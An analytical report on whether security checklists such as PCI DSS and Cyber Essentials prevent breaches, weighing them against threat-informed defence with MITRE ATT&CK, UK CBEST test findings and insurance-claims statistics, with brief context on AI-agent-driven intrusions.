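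If these accounts are right, the list already covered several of Target's failures, and an assessor had passed the company anyway. The contractor's login suggests a problem of scope, since the attackers started outside the part that Trustwave had certified. So the case supports the complaints about audits and scope much better than the complaint that minimum requirements are too low. It doesn't show that certification weakened Target, because we don't know what the company would have done without it.

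The credit agency Equifax was certified to ISO 27001 when attackers stole data on more than 143 million people in 2017. In *Moving Fast and Breaking Things*, Fiebig (2019) points out that a fix for the flaw already existed and that, by Equifax's account, one employee forgot to install it. He thinks regulations and standards have not had the practical effect their makers hoped for. But he still proposes a list, limited to actions that would have prevented incidents investigated publicly, as they are in aviation.

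### "No compliant company has been breached"

Defenders of PCI DSS usually answer cases like Target's by saying that investigators have yet to find a compromised organisation that was compliant at the time. Visa's chief risk officer, Ellen Richey, made this claim (CU Times, 2009), as did Bob Russo, who ran the PCI council. The analyst firm Securosis harshly rejected Russo's claim.

The best evidence for the reply is in Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary*. Verizon had investigated nearly 300 payment card breaches between 2010 and 2016, and none of the victims was fully compliant at the time of the breach. Chance can't explain this. If compliance made no difference and 28% of companies were fully compliant at any given time, which is roughly Verizon's figure, about 84 of 300 victims should have been compliant.

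Compliance may protect companies extremely well, or investigators may apply a much stricter test after a breach than assessors do before one. We suspect both are partly true, but the second could account for a lot. PCI DSS 3.2 has 851 controls by the 2020 study's count. If a company had a 99.5% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it would meet all of them only about 1.4% of the time (0.995 to the power of 851). Real controls aren't independent, but an investigator who already knows how the attackers got in should usually find a failed one easily. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to examine unbreached companies as thoroughly as breached ones.

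A finding of non-compliance can also cost a breached company money. Visa may waive penalties if a forensic investigation finds no evidence of non-compliance before and during the breach, according to its *Account information security program and PCI*. Star Tribune's *Target expects challenge from card companies over data breach* reports that Target told investors it expected the card networks' investigator to claim it had not been compliant. Securosis' *Some Follow-Up Questions for Bob Russo, General Manager of the PCI Council* asks whether the council would ever publicly uphold the certificate of a company that had suffered a breach.

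Customers and business partners see a company's certificate before any breach. If investigators always find afterwards that the certified company wasn't really compliant, the controls may not be at fault, but the certificate was a poor guide to whether they were in place.

### Claims that no evidence could refute

In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research explains why arguments like this one are so hard to settle. We can observe a break-in, but we can never observe that a system is secure, because the break-in may not have happened yet. To refute the claim that a control is *necessary*, we would need to find a secure system without it, and we can't identify one. Herley used a six-letter password at a large online shop for 15 years without trouble, but this doesn't prove that longer passwords are unnecessary, since someone might guess his tomorrow.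 One successful attack on a system that has all the controls in a set, however, refutes the claim that the set is *sufficient*.

The claim that "no compliant company has been breached" implies that compliance is enough to prevent a breach. We can test this only if someone judges whether each breached company was compliant without using the breach as evidence. If any breach counts as proof that a control was missing, the claim is true by definition, and we learn nothing from it about how well the controls work.

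Herley's argument also applies to the critics of compliance. "Compliance weakens defence" is too vague to refute unless they say who should do worse, at what, and compared with whom. They could make the claim testable by predicting, for example, that companies which seek certification will do worse in authorised attacks than similar companies which don't. Simply comparing break-ins might not settle the question because, as Herley notes, adaptive attackers may leave one weakness alone while an easier route is open. A control that fixes that weakness would then seem to make no difference.

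He also thinks that lists tend to grow. A new attack can always justify adding a control, but no observation can show that an old one was unnecessary, so useless measures pile up and nobody can rank them by importance. This is persuasive but a little too strong, since people can still drop a rule when they find that it does harm, as NIST did when it stopped supporting regular password changes. Even so, *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions* (Apthorpe, Beavers and colleagues, 2024) examined 135 American and Canadian colleges and universities and found that outdated rules on password expiry and composition were still common. The institutions that keep those rules would be better off complying with the current list.

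## The case for planning from attackers' methods

Even if nobody can rank the measures on a security list by importance, as Herley argues, an organisation can rank them by what attackers do, which is the idea behind threat-informed defence. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) describes it as a continuous loop of gathering intelligence about attackers, putting defences in place and testing them. The center works with member companies and belongs to MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government.

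Most people who plan this way use ATT&CK, MITRE's free catalogue of attackers' methods, which MITRE (2026) says is "grounded in real-world observations". A tactic in ATT&CK is what the attacker wants at some stage, such as an administrator's privileges. A technique is a general way of getting it, and a procedure is exactly what a particular attacker did. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October version has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 narrower sub-techniques for business networks, along with entries on 178 groups of attackers.

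### One firm, from likely attackers to a test

A hypothetical accountancy firm with 120 staff and a Cyber Essentials certificate starts by deciding which losses would harm it most and who is likely to attack it. In Help Net Security's *Moving beyond checkbox security for true resilience*, William Booth, who directs MITRE's evaluations of security products, recommends starting this way. He says that not every organisation will face a hostile state, and that ransomware may be the more likely threat. The firm decides to plan for criminals who copy clients' tax records, encrypt the originals and demand money.

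It then looks up ransomware groups in ATT&CK, notes the techniques that keep recurring, and compares them with its own controls.

| What the criminals do | What the firm has | What is missing | Order of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone the helpdesk and get a login reset | Multifactor authentication | Any check on who is calling | 1 |
| Take an administrator's password from a captured laptop | Separate administrator accounts | A different local password on each laptop | 2 |
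| Encrypt the files | Anti-malware software and backups | A backup they can't reach from the network | 3 |
| Move to the file server by remote desktop | A firewall facing the internet | Barriers inside the network | 4 |
| Copy files out | Nothing | An alert for large transfers, and someone to read it | 5 |

The ranking follows advice in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Moving Forward* to begin with simple steps that have a large effect. Calling staff back on a known number takes almost no effort, while watching for unusual transfers takes somebody's time every day.

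Finally, the firm imitates the attack. A tester phones the helpdesk posing as a partner, then tries to reach the file server from an ordinary laptop. MITRE's free tool Caldera can automate some of the technical steps. The firm fixes whatever let the tester through, then repeats the cycle.

The firm wouldn't have lost its certificate over the last three gaps. A checklist can miss the helpdesk gap, for example, because an assessor could confirm that multifactor authentication was on without learning that a caller could persuade the helpdesk to reset it.

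Booth calls compliance a critical foundation and tells security chiefs to meet their legal requirements first, but he thinks stopping there can create an illusion of safety. He would then spend a limited budget on defending against the most likely and most damaging attacks, and test regularly. Checklists can also be used together with planning from attackers' methods. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* describe a project that matches the CIS Controls to ATT&CK techniques, so that a firm following the controls can see which techniques they don't cover.

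The case is sensible, but Booth gives no figures for how many break-ins the method prevents. The best public evidence on what the method finds comes from banking.

### What testers found in British finance

Britain's financial regulators use a scheme called CBEST to test systemically important banks, insurers and market operators. Threat-intelligence specialists work out who might plausibly attack the firm and how. Testers then carry out those attacks on the firm's live systems, and the firm plans its repairs. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* contrasts these live attacks with a traditional audit.

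The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, normally requires financial firms that the authorities select to undergo a similar test at least every three years. The European Central Bank's TIBER-EU framework sets out how to run these tests.

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 assessments. The testers most often played highly capable state hackers, organised criminals and malicious insiders. They exploited weaknesses that would embarrass a much smaller firm:

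- unpatched or inconsistently configured computers
- weak passwords, and passwords that staff kept in spreadsheets or open shared folders
- accounts with far more access than they needed
- poor separation between parts of the network, including between development and live systems
- helpdesks that did little or nothing to check who was calling
- monitoring too badly tuned to notice the early stages of an attack.

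The regulators counted 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. They don't say how many of the 13 firms had each weakness. But the general finding isn't new, since the Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) and *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024) also stressed basic cyber hygiene.

Supporters of baseline lists can fairly cite the first three items in their favour, since such lists typically cover them. Testers asked to imitate a foreign intelligence service often didn't need to do anything clever. In its contribution to the 2025 report, the NCSC suggests firms consider Cyber Essentials or the Cyber Assessment Framework.

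Supporters of threat-informed defence can point out that these tests used their method. The companies tested are some of the most closely supervised in Britain, and it still took a simulated attack to show where the basics were missing. The results are weaker evidence about the companies' more advanced defences, because a tester who finds a password in a spreadsheet has no reason to try anything harder.

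A lack of knowledge about attackers doesn't seem to have been the firms' problem, since they rated their own threat intelligence above target in every area assessed. The regulators suspect that some firms produce intelligence that doesn't match what the business needs. *Measure Threat Informed Defense*, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, sets out a scoring method that gives intelligence more weight than testing. The center bases that weighting on its members' experience and its "best engineering judgment". The firms' self-assessed scores may be inflated, but the CBEST results suggest that testing deserves more weight than the center gives it.

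### Whether small firms can do it

A bank can pay for a simulated attack, but the accountancy firm may struggle to afford one. Happe and Cito (2023) interviewed 12 professional testers, mostly in central Europe, for *Understanding Hackers' Work*. They report that a covert simulated attack takes three or four people at least 30 days, while a scan for known weaknesses takes one person two to four days. Skilled testers are also scarce.

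The earlier steps also take skill. *MITRE ATT&CK Applications in Cybersecurity and The Way Forward* (2025), a review of research on the catalogue, reports that matching real events to techniques is laborious and subjective, and that small security teams face significant barriers.

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense replies in *MITRE INFORM* that organisations of any size can use threat-informed methods. Booth suggests that organisations short of staff buy managed security services and use free tools. These suggestions are reasonable, but they don't show that small firms succeed in using the methods. The center developed its INFORM assessment with AttackIQ, Fortinet, HCA Healthcare, Infineon and Lloyds Banking Group, none of them small.

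A small firm can do a reduced version, as the accountants did when they phoned their own helpdesk. For the rest, it may do better to use someone else's analysis, such as a good baseline list, particularly one drawn from attack data. Testing may also get cheaper now that AI agents can carry out much of an intrusion, which they couldn't when Happe and Cito did their interviews.

### When the catalogue becomes a checklist

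A security team can easily turn ATT&CK into another checklist by colouring green each technique it has a defence against, then trying to make the whole chart green. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) examines how informative such a chart is.

Researchers studied Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, three commercial products that look for signs of intrusion on computers. These products rely largely on detection rules, which search for specific activity, such as a command that clears a computer's logs. Vendors label the rules with ATT&CK techniques. In October 2022, Carbon Black had at least one rule for 55% of the 191 techniques, Splunk for 52% and Elastic for 48%. When the researchers counted only rules that the vendor scored as high risk or above, Splunk's coverage fell to 25% and Elastic's to 26%. Carbon Black didn't publish risk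 scores. Analysts are likely to look at high-risk alerts first, so the lower figures may be closer to what a busy team would catch.

None of the three products had a rule for 53 of the techniques, mostly for good reasons. The researchers found no effective way to detect 21 of them. Others happen outside what the products monitor, as when an attacker studies a company's social media. A vendor that insisted on complete coverage would have to add rules that raise many false alarms, and customers might end up worse protected.

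The labels were also inconsistent. The researchers found 37 threats, such as particular pieces of malware, for which at least two products had dedicated rules. For 19 of these, no two products shared a technique label. For example, Elastic and Splunk had nearly identical rules for suspicious use of nslookup, a utility that looks up internet addresses, but Elastic's label implied that the attacker was controlling the machine, while Splunk's implied that the attacker was stealing data. A company could therefore turn a red square green by switching products, without detecting anything new.

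MITRE discourages this use of its catalogue. It tells users in its guidelines not to shout "Bingo" when they have covered a technique. But a company that assesses cyber risk told Virkud and colleagues that its customers took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure". Critics of compliance complain about the same mistake, and it's arguably worse here, because a green square may mean only that a rule exists for one way of carrying out the technique, whereas a firm that ticks "updates within 14 days" has at least named a protection.

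The 2022 percentages are out of date, but the problem remains. In *Beyond the Heatmap*, a post for MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, Feffer (2026) asks what "covered" means on these charts. The center now offers two further measures, defined in its *Published Projects*. Implementation coverage is the number of distinct ways of performing a technique that a rule can observe, and detection quality is how robust and precise the underlying signals are. When the center applied these measures to the methods of Volt Typhoon, a group that targets American critical infrastructure, it found that high technique coverage could hide gaps in both.

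Rules can also get weaker while their labels stay the same. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) traces nine years of changes to 2,355 rules in Sigma, a public collection. Exceptions accumulate as people add them to stop false alarms. If a rule is the only one for its technique, an attacker whose activity fits an exception can avoid detection, though the technique's square on the chart is still green.

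The best remedy is the last step of the method, in which a team carries out the technique on its own network and soon learns whether anyone notices. Organisations that stop at the chart skip the step that most distinguishes threat-informed defence from a checklist.

### Methods that nobody has recorded

ATT&CK contains only behaviour that people have verified repeatedly. MITRE staff told Virkud and colleagues that the biggest misconception about the catalogue is that it is complete. An organisation that plans from it therefore prepares for attacks that others have already experienced. Rule-based detection has the same limit. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) points out that it can't identify techniques or variants that nobody has yet modelled.

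How much this matters depends on how fast attackers' methods change. The catalogue grew from 191 techniques in the version Virkud and colleagues used to 227 in October 2026, which isn't much for four years of constant attacks. But the count partly reflects how MITRE classifies methods. In April 2026, it split the defence evasion tactic in two (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Slow growth might also mean that the cataloguers are cautious.

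MITRE now publishes more quickly on the methods that change fastest. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, ATLAS, ATT&CK's companion catalogue of attacks on AI systems, is now released monthly, and its team has begun to publish rapid reports on major incidents. The October version of ATT&CK added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems and techniques that use AI. Other organisations publish sooner. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), which offers advice on defending against the new attack frameworks, came out on 30 October, within two months of the rise in attacks that the NCSC describes.

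In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. They recorded 13,873 actions, all of which fitted existing ATT&CK categories. This supports CISA's claim that the methods are familiar, but less strongly than it seems, because the researchers chose accounts with enough detail to map, and people who sort actions into broad categories will usually find one that fits.

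The researchers did find that the version of ATT&CK they used had no entry for an AI agent that links the stages of an attack and decides what to do next. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025, the attackers used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts rated medium risk had each used. Yet the campaign received the highest possible risk score, because an agent carried out much of the work without human direction. A defender who looked only at the list of techniques would have thought the campaign fairly ordinary.

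### When the attacker tries every route

The accountancy firm assumed that criminals have habits. A gang that usually phones helpdesks will probably phone the firm's helpdesk, and if the call fails it may move on to another firm, so defences against less popular techniques could wait. This assumption is much weaker for an AI agent that tries another route when one fails. Its techniques may all be in the catalogue, but the firm can't tell which it will use or in what order. A gap that few attackers used to try is now about as dangerous as any other that gives the same access.

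"The attacker's usual methods" could still be a meaningful phrase if it refers to the agent's behaviour rather than its choice of technique. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked campaigns in which AI agents used standard tools but left distinct traces of their own. Those traces can help a firm detect an agent whichever route it takes, but not decide which gap to close.

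For prevention, it is better to look for choke points, the steps that many routes share. Suppose an agent could get into the accountancy firm in ten different ways, but always needs an administrator's account to encrypt the file server. If the firm closes nine of the ten routes, the agent uses the tenth. If administrator accounts work only from two locked-down computers, all ten routes become much harder to finish. The firm no longer has to guess which route the attacker prefers, so it should rank its gaps by what they lead to. The laptop passwords and the barriers inside the network would then move ahead of the helpdesk.

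Attack Flow, a tool from MITRE's center, diagrams how the steps of an incident connect. Comparing these diagrams could help a firm find steps that recur, though an agent may connect them differently next time.

Choke points only work if the attacker has to pass through them. An agent that takes over one accountant's cloud login can copy every file that person can open, without needing an administrator's account or access to the file server. The firm would need a separate limit on cloud access, such as letting each accountant open only their own clients' records.

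Detection also had large gaps at these later stages. Virkud and colleagues found that only two of the nine techniques for moving between computers had a rule in all three products, and four had no rule in any. Of the nine techniques for sending data out, one had a rule in all three products and five had none. These gaps make it risky to rely on detecting an intruder at the choke point, and favour controls that block the step outright.

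CISA's list of recommended actions already includes most of those controls, such as least access and separate network zones. Planning from attackers' methods mainly helps a firm decide where to allow no exceptions. For the accountants, that means applying the controls to every administrator account, including the one a former contractor set up three years ago.

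## Whether organisations that follow lists suffer fewer breaches

Records of what happened to organisations that followed a list should be a better guide than arguments about how lists ought to work. In an October 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, Clark, then Britain's cyber security minister, said the government had always believed in the Cyber Essentials scheme and "can now prove" that it improves security. As proof, she said that organisations with Cyber Essentials were 92% less likely to claim on their insurance than those without it.

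### Where the 92% comes from

*A decade of Cyber Essentials*, written by Anne W as NCSC's head of industry assurance, attributes the figure to the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification. According to IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance*, the insurer, AIG, covers organisations that are based in the UK or the Crown Dependencies, have a turnover under £20 million, certify the whole organisation and opt in. The policy pays up to £25,000 in total, after the organisation has paid the first £1,000. It doesn't cover money stolen electronically or through cyber fraud.

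The figure therefore covers fairly small organisations and only some of their losses. If a thief takes over a bookkeeper's email account and redirects a payment, the policy won't replace the money, and the firm may have little else to claim for.

The firms that the certified ones are compared with are harder to identify. DSIT describes an earlier version of the figure, an 80% reduction based on claims from 2022, as a comparison with organisations that had "the same insurance policy" but no certificate. That is puzzling, because the free policy comes only with a certificate, and a firm can't renew it without renewing the certificate. Perhaps the comparison firms bought similar cover from the same insurer. None of the official statements discussed here explains this or gives the number of firms and claims in each group.

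If the comparison firms did buy their cover, they probably differed from the certified firms in ways that affect claims:

- A firm that pays for cyber insurance may have a particular reason to expect trouble.
- It may also be larger, since the £20 million limit applies only to the free policy.
- It is more likely to remember that it has insurance. Assured (2025) reports that 20% of the security decision-makers in a government survey didn't know whether their organisation had a policy. A firm that ticked a box for free cover during an assessment could easily forget it.

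Each of these differences would widen the gap even if no control had stopped an attack. There may also be a bias in the other direction. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance research body, points out that insurers influence the security of the firms they cover. If AIG made the comparison firms adopt some of the same controls, the gap would understate the controls' effect.

The official figure has also changed a good deal.

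| Published | Official claim | Certified firms' claims as a share of the others' |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Certified small and medium-sized firms are 60% less likely to need to claim | 40% |
| 2023 | Certified organisations make 80% fewer claims | 20% |
| 2024 onwards | Certified organisations make 92% fewer claims, or are 92% less likely to claim | 8% |

The 60% figure appears in NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* (2022), and the 92% figure was in circulation by September 2024, when IASME published its *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024). If all three figures measured the same thing, certified firms' relative claim rate fell by four-fifths in about two years. Yet Anne W says the basic set of controls has stayed the same since 2014. NCSC has updated the detailed requirements, but it is hard to believe they made the scheme five times as effective. A change in the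 comparison group or the mix of certified firms seems more likely.

Small numbers of claims could also explain some of the difference between certified and uncertified firms. If, hypothetically, certified firms made four claims in a year instead of the 50 expected at the uncertified firms' rate, that would be a 92% reduction. But with so few claims, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 80% to 98%.

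The government can't easily check the 92% figure. In a parliamentary answer republished on Parallel Parliament, it said it didn't hold the number of payouts because the insurance is a commercial arrangement between certificate holders and IASME. *Cybercrime*, a minister's written answer from December 2025 (Narayan, 2025), adds that the government knows which organisations hold certificates but not whether they reported an incident in the past year. The minister still gave the 92% figure as his reason for being confident in the controls.

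He shifts from certificates to controls, as official publications often do. The government's overview page, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, credits the reduction to organisations "with the Cyber Essentials controls in place". But a firm can have the controls without the certificate. According to DSIT, 20% of businesses in the 2023 Cyber Security Breaches Survey said they had controls in all five areas, far more than were certified. If some of the uncertified firms in the insurer's data had the controls, the comparison understates the benefit of the controls, though it may still exaggerate that of the certificate.

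### How careful firms can make a scheme look better

The most serious problem with the 92% is selection bias, since careful firms are probably more likely to certify and would have made fewer claims anyway. The following invented figures show how much this could matter.

| Invented example | Claims per 1,000 firms a year |
|---|---|
| Uncertified firms | 50 |
| Certified firms, if they had never joined the scheme | 10 |
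| Certified firms, as members of the scheme | 4 |

The scheme cuts its members' claims from 10 to 4, or by 60%. Someone who sees only the claims records will compare non-members' 50 claims with members' 4 and find a 92% reduction. Of that 46-claim difference, 40 are due to the kind of firm that joins and 6 to the scheme.

The effect would be smaller still if some certified firms forgot they were insured. If half of those that suffered an insured loss never claimed, the true rate would be eight losses per 1,000, and the scheme would have prevented only 20% of the losses expected without it. Selection, however, could hide some of the benefit, because many certified firms supply the government, which may attract attackers. If certified firms would have made 80 claims per 1,000 without the scheme, its effect would be 95%, slightly more than the raw gap.

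DSIT's survey gives some reason to think that certified firms are more careful. It found that 26% of current and former certificate holders also had ISO 27001, compared with 11% of organisations that had never held Cyber Essentials. Only 53% of holders used no other security standard, compared with 72% of the others. The researchers weighted the results to make the organisations in the two groups similar in size, so size probably doesn't explain the difference. Some firms adopted ISO 27001 after Cyber Essentials, and the scheme may have led them to do so. But the IT industry had the most certificates, followed by finance and consultancy, and certification doesn't determine which industry a firm is in.

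The assessment itself does little to separate good firms from bad. NCSC gives a failure rate of 1.1% for the year to March 2025, before the stricter marking rules of April 2026. Some applicants will have fixed their weaknesses in order to pass, which is the scheme's purpose. But with so few failures, most of the difference between certified and uncertified firms must come from who applies and what they do beforehand.

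### How few firms certify

Selection is a greater worry when only a small and unusual minority joins. *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a record 61,430 certificates in the year to June 2026, up 20%. That total counts firms with Cyber Essentials Plus twice, because every Plus certificate starts with a basic one (CyberSmart, *Cyber Essentials Statistics*, 2026). There were 46,245 basic certificates, nearly three-quarters of them renewals.

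| Size of employer | Share certified, July 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Large (250 or more staff) | 52% |
| Medium (50–249) | 24% |
| Small (10–49) | 7.4% |
| Micro (fewer than 10) | 1.4% |

These CyberSmart estimates cover only businesses with employees. Including the self-employed, Britain has about 5.7 million small and medium-sized businesses, of which fewer than 1% are certified. Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI said in The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* in 2024 that such low uptake made it hard to know whether the scheme was value for money.

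The 92% figure comes from organisations that receive the free insurance, which is limited to those with a turnover under £20 million. Most of these are small or micro organisations, among which certification is rarest and selection bias is probably strongest. A comparison among large employers might be fairly informative, because certificates are no longer unusual there.

If certified firms claim less, an insurer such as AIG can profitably cover them whether the scheme made them safer or merely attracted safe firms. A customer choosing between two suppliers can use the certificate in the same way. But a firm deciding whether to certify wants to know how much certification will reduce its own risk.

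Selection also means the scheme could do more good among firms that haven't joined. In the invented example, certification prevented six claims per 1,000 among careful firms. If it also cut careless firms' claims by 60%, from 50 to 20 per 1,000, it would prevent 30. This assumes that careless firms would adopt the controls instead of just learning what to write on the form.

The government's latest offer may bring in more careless firms. Besides the 75% discount for smaller firms, DCMS says more than 230 businesses that have signed its Cyber Resilience Pledge will be able to refer groups of their suppliers for free certification. If the number of careless firms joining equalled the number of careful firms already certified, certified firms would average 12 claims per 1,000. The advertised reduction would drop from 92% to 76%, even though the scheme would be preventing more claims than before.

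### What the government's evaluation measured

Clark launched DSIT's impact evaluation in the same speech and presented it as further evidence that the scheme works. The evaluation did not itself measure how many attacks succeeded. Pye Tait, the consultants who carried it out, explain that a firm may never have been attacked or may not want to disclose an attack. They considered surveying firms before and after certification, which would have helped address selection bias, but chose to compare certified with uncertified organisations because that was quicker.

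Between October and December 2023, the researchers surveyed 606 organisations that held or had held a certificate and 516 that never had. They also interviewed 33 of the scheme's users. Certificate holders got an online link from IASME or from one of the companies that assess applicants, all of which have an interest in the scheme. Nobody knows how many organisations received the link. The researchers reached most of the other group by telephone, and only 6% of those they contacted took part. Some refused because they didn't feel confident talking about security, so the survey may have missed some of the weakest firms.

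| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| 82% of users are confident that the controls protect against common threats | Users' opinion |
| 91% say the scheme made them more confident of being protected | Users' opinion |
| 76% took further precautions beyond the scheme | Users' account of what they did |
| 8% noticed fewer incidents after using the scheme to manage suppliers, 35% did not, and 57% couldn't tell | Users' recollection |
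| Certified organisations make 80% fewer insurance claims | Insurance data, by way of NCSC |
| The controls dealt with 99% of 200 vulnerabilities | An earlier technical study |

The confidence figures are weak evidence that certification protects organisations, because organisations that had never been certified were about as confident in their understanding and their defences.

Certificate holders rated their concern about a successful attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for firms without certificates. This is weak evidence against the criticism that certificates make people complacent. But worried firms may be more likely to certify, and the same holders said that certification had made them feel better protected. Only a survey of the same firms before and after certification could show which effect was stronger.

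Some of the interviews are more persuasive than the percentages. A large private business said that Cyber Essentials had alerted it to 500 or 600 computers nearing the end of their supported life, which nobody would otherwise have been monitoring. Marl International, a lighting manufacturer, thought it already met about 90% of the requirements, then found further faults during the Plus assessment. Certification exposed real gaps in both firms' coverage. We can't tell how common such discoveries are, but they are hard to explain as a selection effect.

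### A company that asked its whole network to certify

Clark also said that organisations which require their suppliers to be certified have fewer incidents involving those suppliers. There is little support for this in the evaluation, where only 8% of users had noticed a reduction. The best example comes from St James's Place, a British wealth management company.

According to the NCSC, the company asked its network of more than 2,800 independent businesses to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus, and security incidents have since fallen by around 80%. This evidence has a big advantage over the insurance data because the company asked careless businesses as well as careful ones, so the result shouldn't depend much on who would have volunteered. The technical test at the Plus level also makes it more likely that the businesses actually had the controls in place.

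The evidence is otherwise thin. NCSC doesn't give the number of incidents, the period or what counted as an incident, and there was no similar network without the requirement to compare against. Companies often introduce strict rules after a bad spell, when incidents would probably have fallen anyway. St James's Place may also have improved other defences at the same time. Its head of cyber security says the reduction "directly correlates" with the controls, but he doesn't explain how he separated their effect from that of other changes. The controls probably caused at least some of the fall, and the figure is a good reason to run a proper study of this kind of requirement.

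### What the controls do to known weaknesses

Technical studies can avoid selection bias altogether, because researchers can assess what the same controls would do to each weakness, however careful the firm is. DSIT summarises two of these studies by Such and colleagues. The 99% figure comes from their 2015 study of 200 vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit from the internet.

*Basic Cyber Hygiene* (2019) examined 20 small and medium-sized firms in four sectors. It found 137 vulnerabilities to which at least one firm was exposed. The controls fully dealt with about 95 of these (69%), partly dealt with about 40 (29%), and had no effect on two (1.5%).

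This is the strongest evidence that the list itself is well chosen, because five familiar controls left hardly any of the weaknesses completely open. But the later result is less reassuring than the 99% that officials usually quote, because an attacker might still have been able to exploit 40 of the weaknesses to some extent.

Neither study counted breaches, and real firms have machines that nobody has updated. The share of vulnerabilities a list closes also isn't the same as the share of attacks it stops. If attackers concentrate on a few vulnerabilities, a list that closes 95 of 137 could stop nearly all attacks or only a few, depending on which vulnerabilities it closes.

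### Why careful firms can report more incidents

Some surveys seem to show that security standards do harm. DSIT cites research by Britain Thinks in which 50% of Cyber Essentials users said someone had targeted them in the past year, compared with 24% of organisations that had never been certified. The government's Cyber Security Longitudinal Survey also found that organisations following at least one security standard were more likely to report an incident.

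There are several ordinary explanations:

- Careful firms notice more. An organisation that keeps logs and trains its staff will recognise attacks that another would miss.
- Firms with valuable data or many systems attract more attackers, and also have more reason to adopt a standard.
- Some firms adopt a standard because they have just had a break-in.
- Surveys often count failed attempts, so a phishing email that a filter blocked may appear as an incident.

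Differences in how many break-ins firms notice can be large enough to reverse a survey's result. In an invented example, 100 careful firms suffer ten break-ins a year and notice eight, while 100 careless firms suffer 20 and notice six. A survey would show more break-ins among the careful firms, although they had half as many. One large organisation in DSIT's interviews described a similar pattern, in which it now recorded more incidents but fewer of them got through.

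Certified firms can report twice as many attacks and still make far fewer insurance claims. Claims are a better measure of harm than reports of being targeted, because a claim normally requires a loss that someone noticed and could put a price on. But claims data still leave out cases where an intruder copies files without anyone realising.

Woods and Böhme (2021), in *SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk*, found this problem throughout the research on security and harm. They separate three things that affect whether a firm is compromised: the quality of its security, its exposure and the level of threat it faces. Simple comparisons that ignore exposure and threat can produce absurd results, such as firms that spend more on security or install more updates suffering more compromises. When researchers account for both, better security does go with fewer compromises, most clearly when they measure security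 in several ways at once.

Firms with the most exposure often have the strongest commercial reasons to get a certificate. A study that measures security only by whether a firm has one, a single yes-or-no indicator, could therefore badly overstate or understate a scheme's usefulness, depending on which firms joined.

### What insurers find about single controls

Insurers and brokers can study security controls one at a time by comparing firms' answers on application forms with their later claims. Marsh McLennan, a large insurance broker, did this in *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023). Its results don't match the order in which controls are usually recommended.

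| What the firm did | How much less likely an incident was |
|---|---|
| Hardened its systems by applying secure baseline settings | Nearly six times |
| Fixed high-severity flaws within seven days | Two times |
| Used multifactor authentication broadly | 1.4 times |

All three are common items on baseline lists, so the results broadly support the lists. The objection to the 92% also applies here. A firm that fixes serious flaws within a week is probably well run in other ways, so some of the benefit attributed to the updates comes from those. Cyber Essentials allows 14 days, and Marsh McLennan found that only 24% of firms met the seven-day standard, which suggests that the ones that did were unusual.

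The small benefit from multifactor authentication is surprising. Being 1.4 times less likely to suffer an incident is a reduction of about 29%, but *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer and colleagues, 2023), a study by Microsoft researchers, found that it cut the risk of account takeover by more than 99%.

Both results can be right, because Microsoft studied accounts and Marsh McLennan studied firms. The control can work almost perfectly on accounts that have it and still only moderately reduce a firm's risk of a breach. A firm with 200 accounts may have it on 190 of them, and an intruder can use one of the other ten or get in through an unpatched server.

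Woods and Seymour reached much the same view in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, a review of academic and industry studies. They concluded that how well a firm implements a control matters more than whether it has the control, and that rules requiring particular controls are therefore unlikely to reduce risk by much. The most effective measure they found was managing the attack surface (knowing and reducing what a firm exposes to the internet), followed by prompt patching.

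Their evidence supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. It is a strong argument against asking a firm only whether it has multifactor authentication. But a rule can also cover how widely a control is applied, as Cyber Essentials now does for cloud logins and urgent updates. A firm assessing itself may still leave out a server it has forgotten.

The evidence is therefore stronger for individual controls than for certificates. Technical studies and insurance data both suggest that patching and reducing exposure prevent attacks, and Microsoft's account data are good evidence for multifactor authentication. The evidence for the certificate consists of an insurance comparison that outsiders can't check, a promising report from one company, and users' opinions. At least some firms found and fixed serious gaps because of certification, but we can't tell from the data whether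 it prevents 20% or 90% of the claims that certified firms would otherwise make.

### Whether any of this covers the attacks of autumn 2026

NCSC reports a rise in AI-driven attacks since September 2026, and all of these results describe attackers from before that rise. The 92% figure is more than two years old, although Muncaster found the government still using it that month. DSIT's evaluation dates from 2023. The latest official breach survey, DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, questioned firms between August and December 2025.

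NCSC's newest incident data come closest. *AI Didn't Create The UK's Cyber Weaknesses* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the agency's 2026 review found 88% of incidents at large organisations began through public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or remote access services. But the review covers the year to 31 August 2026 (NCSC, *Why ‘building strong foundations’ has never mattered more*, 2026), so it stops just before the rise began.

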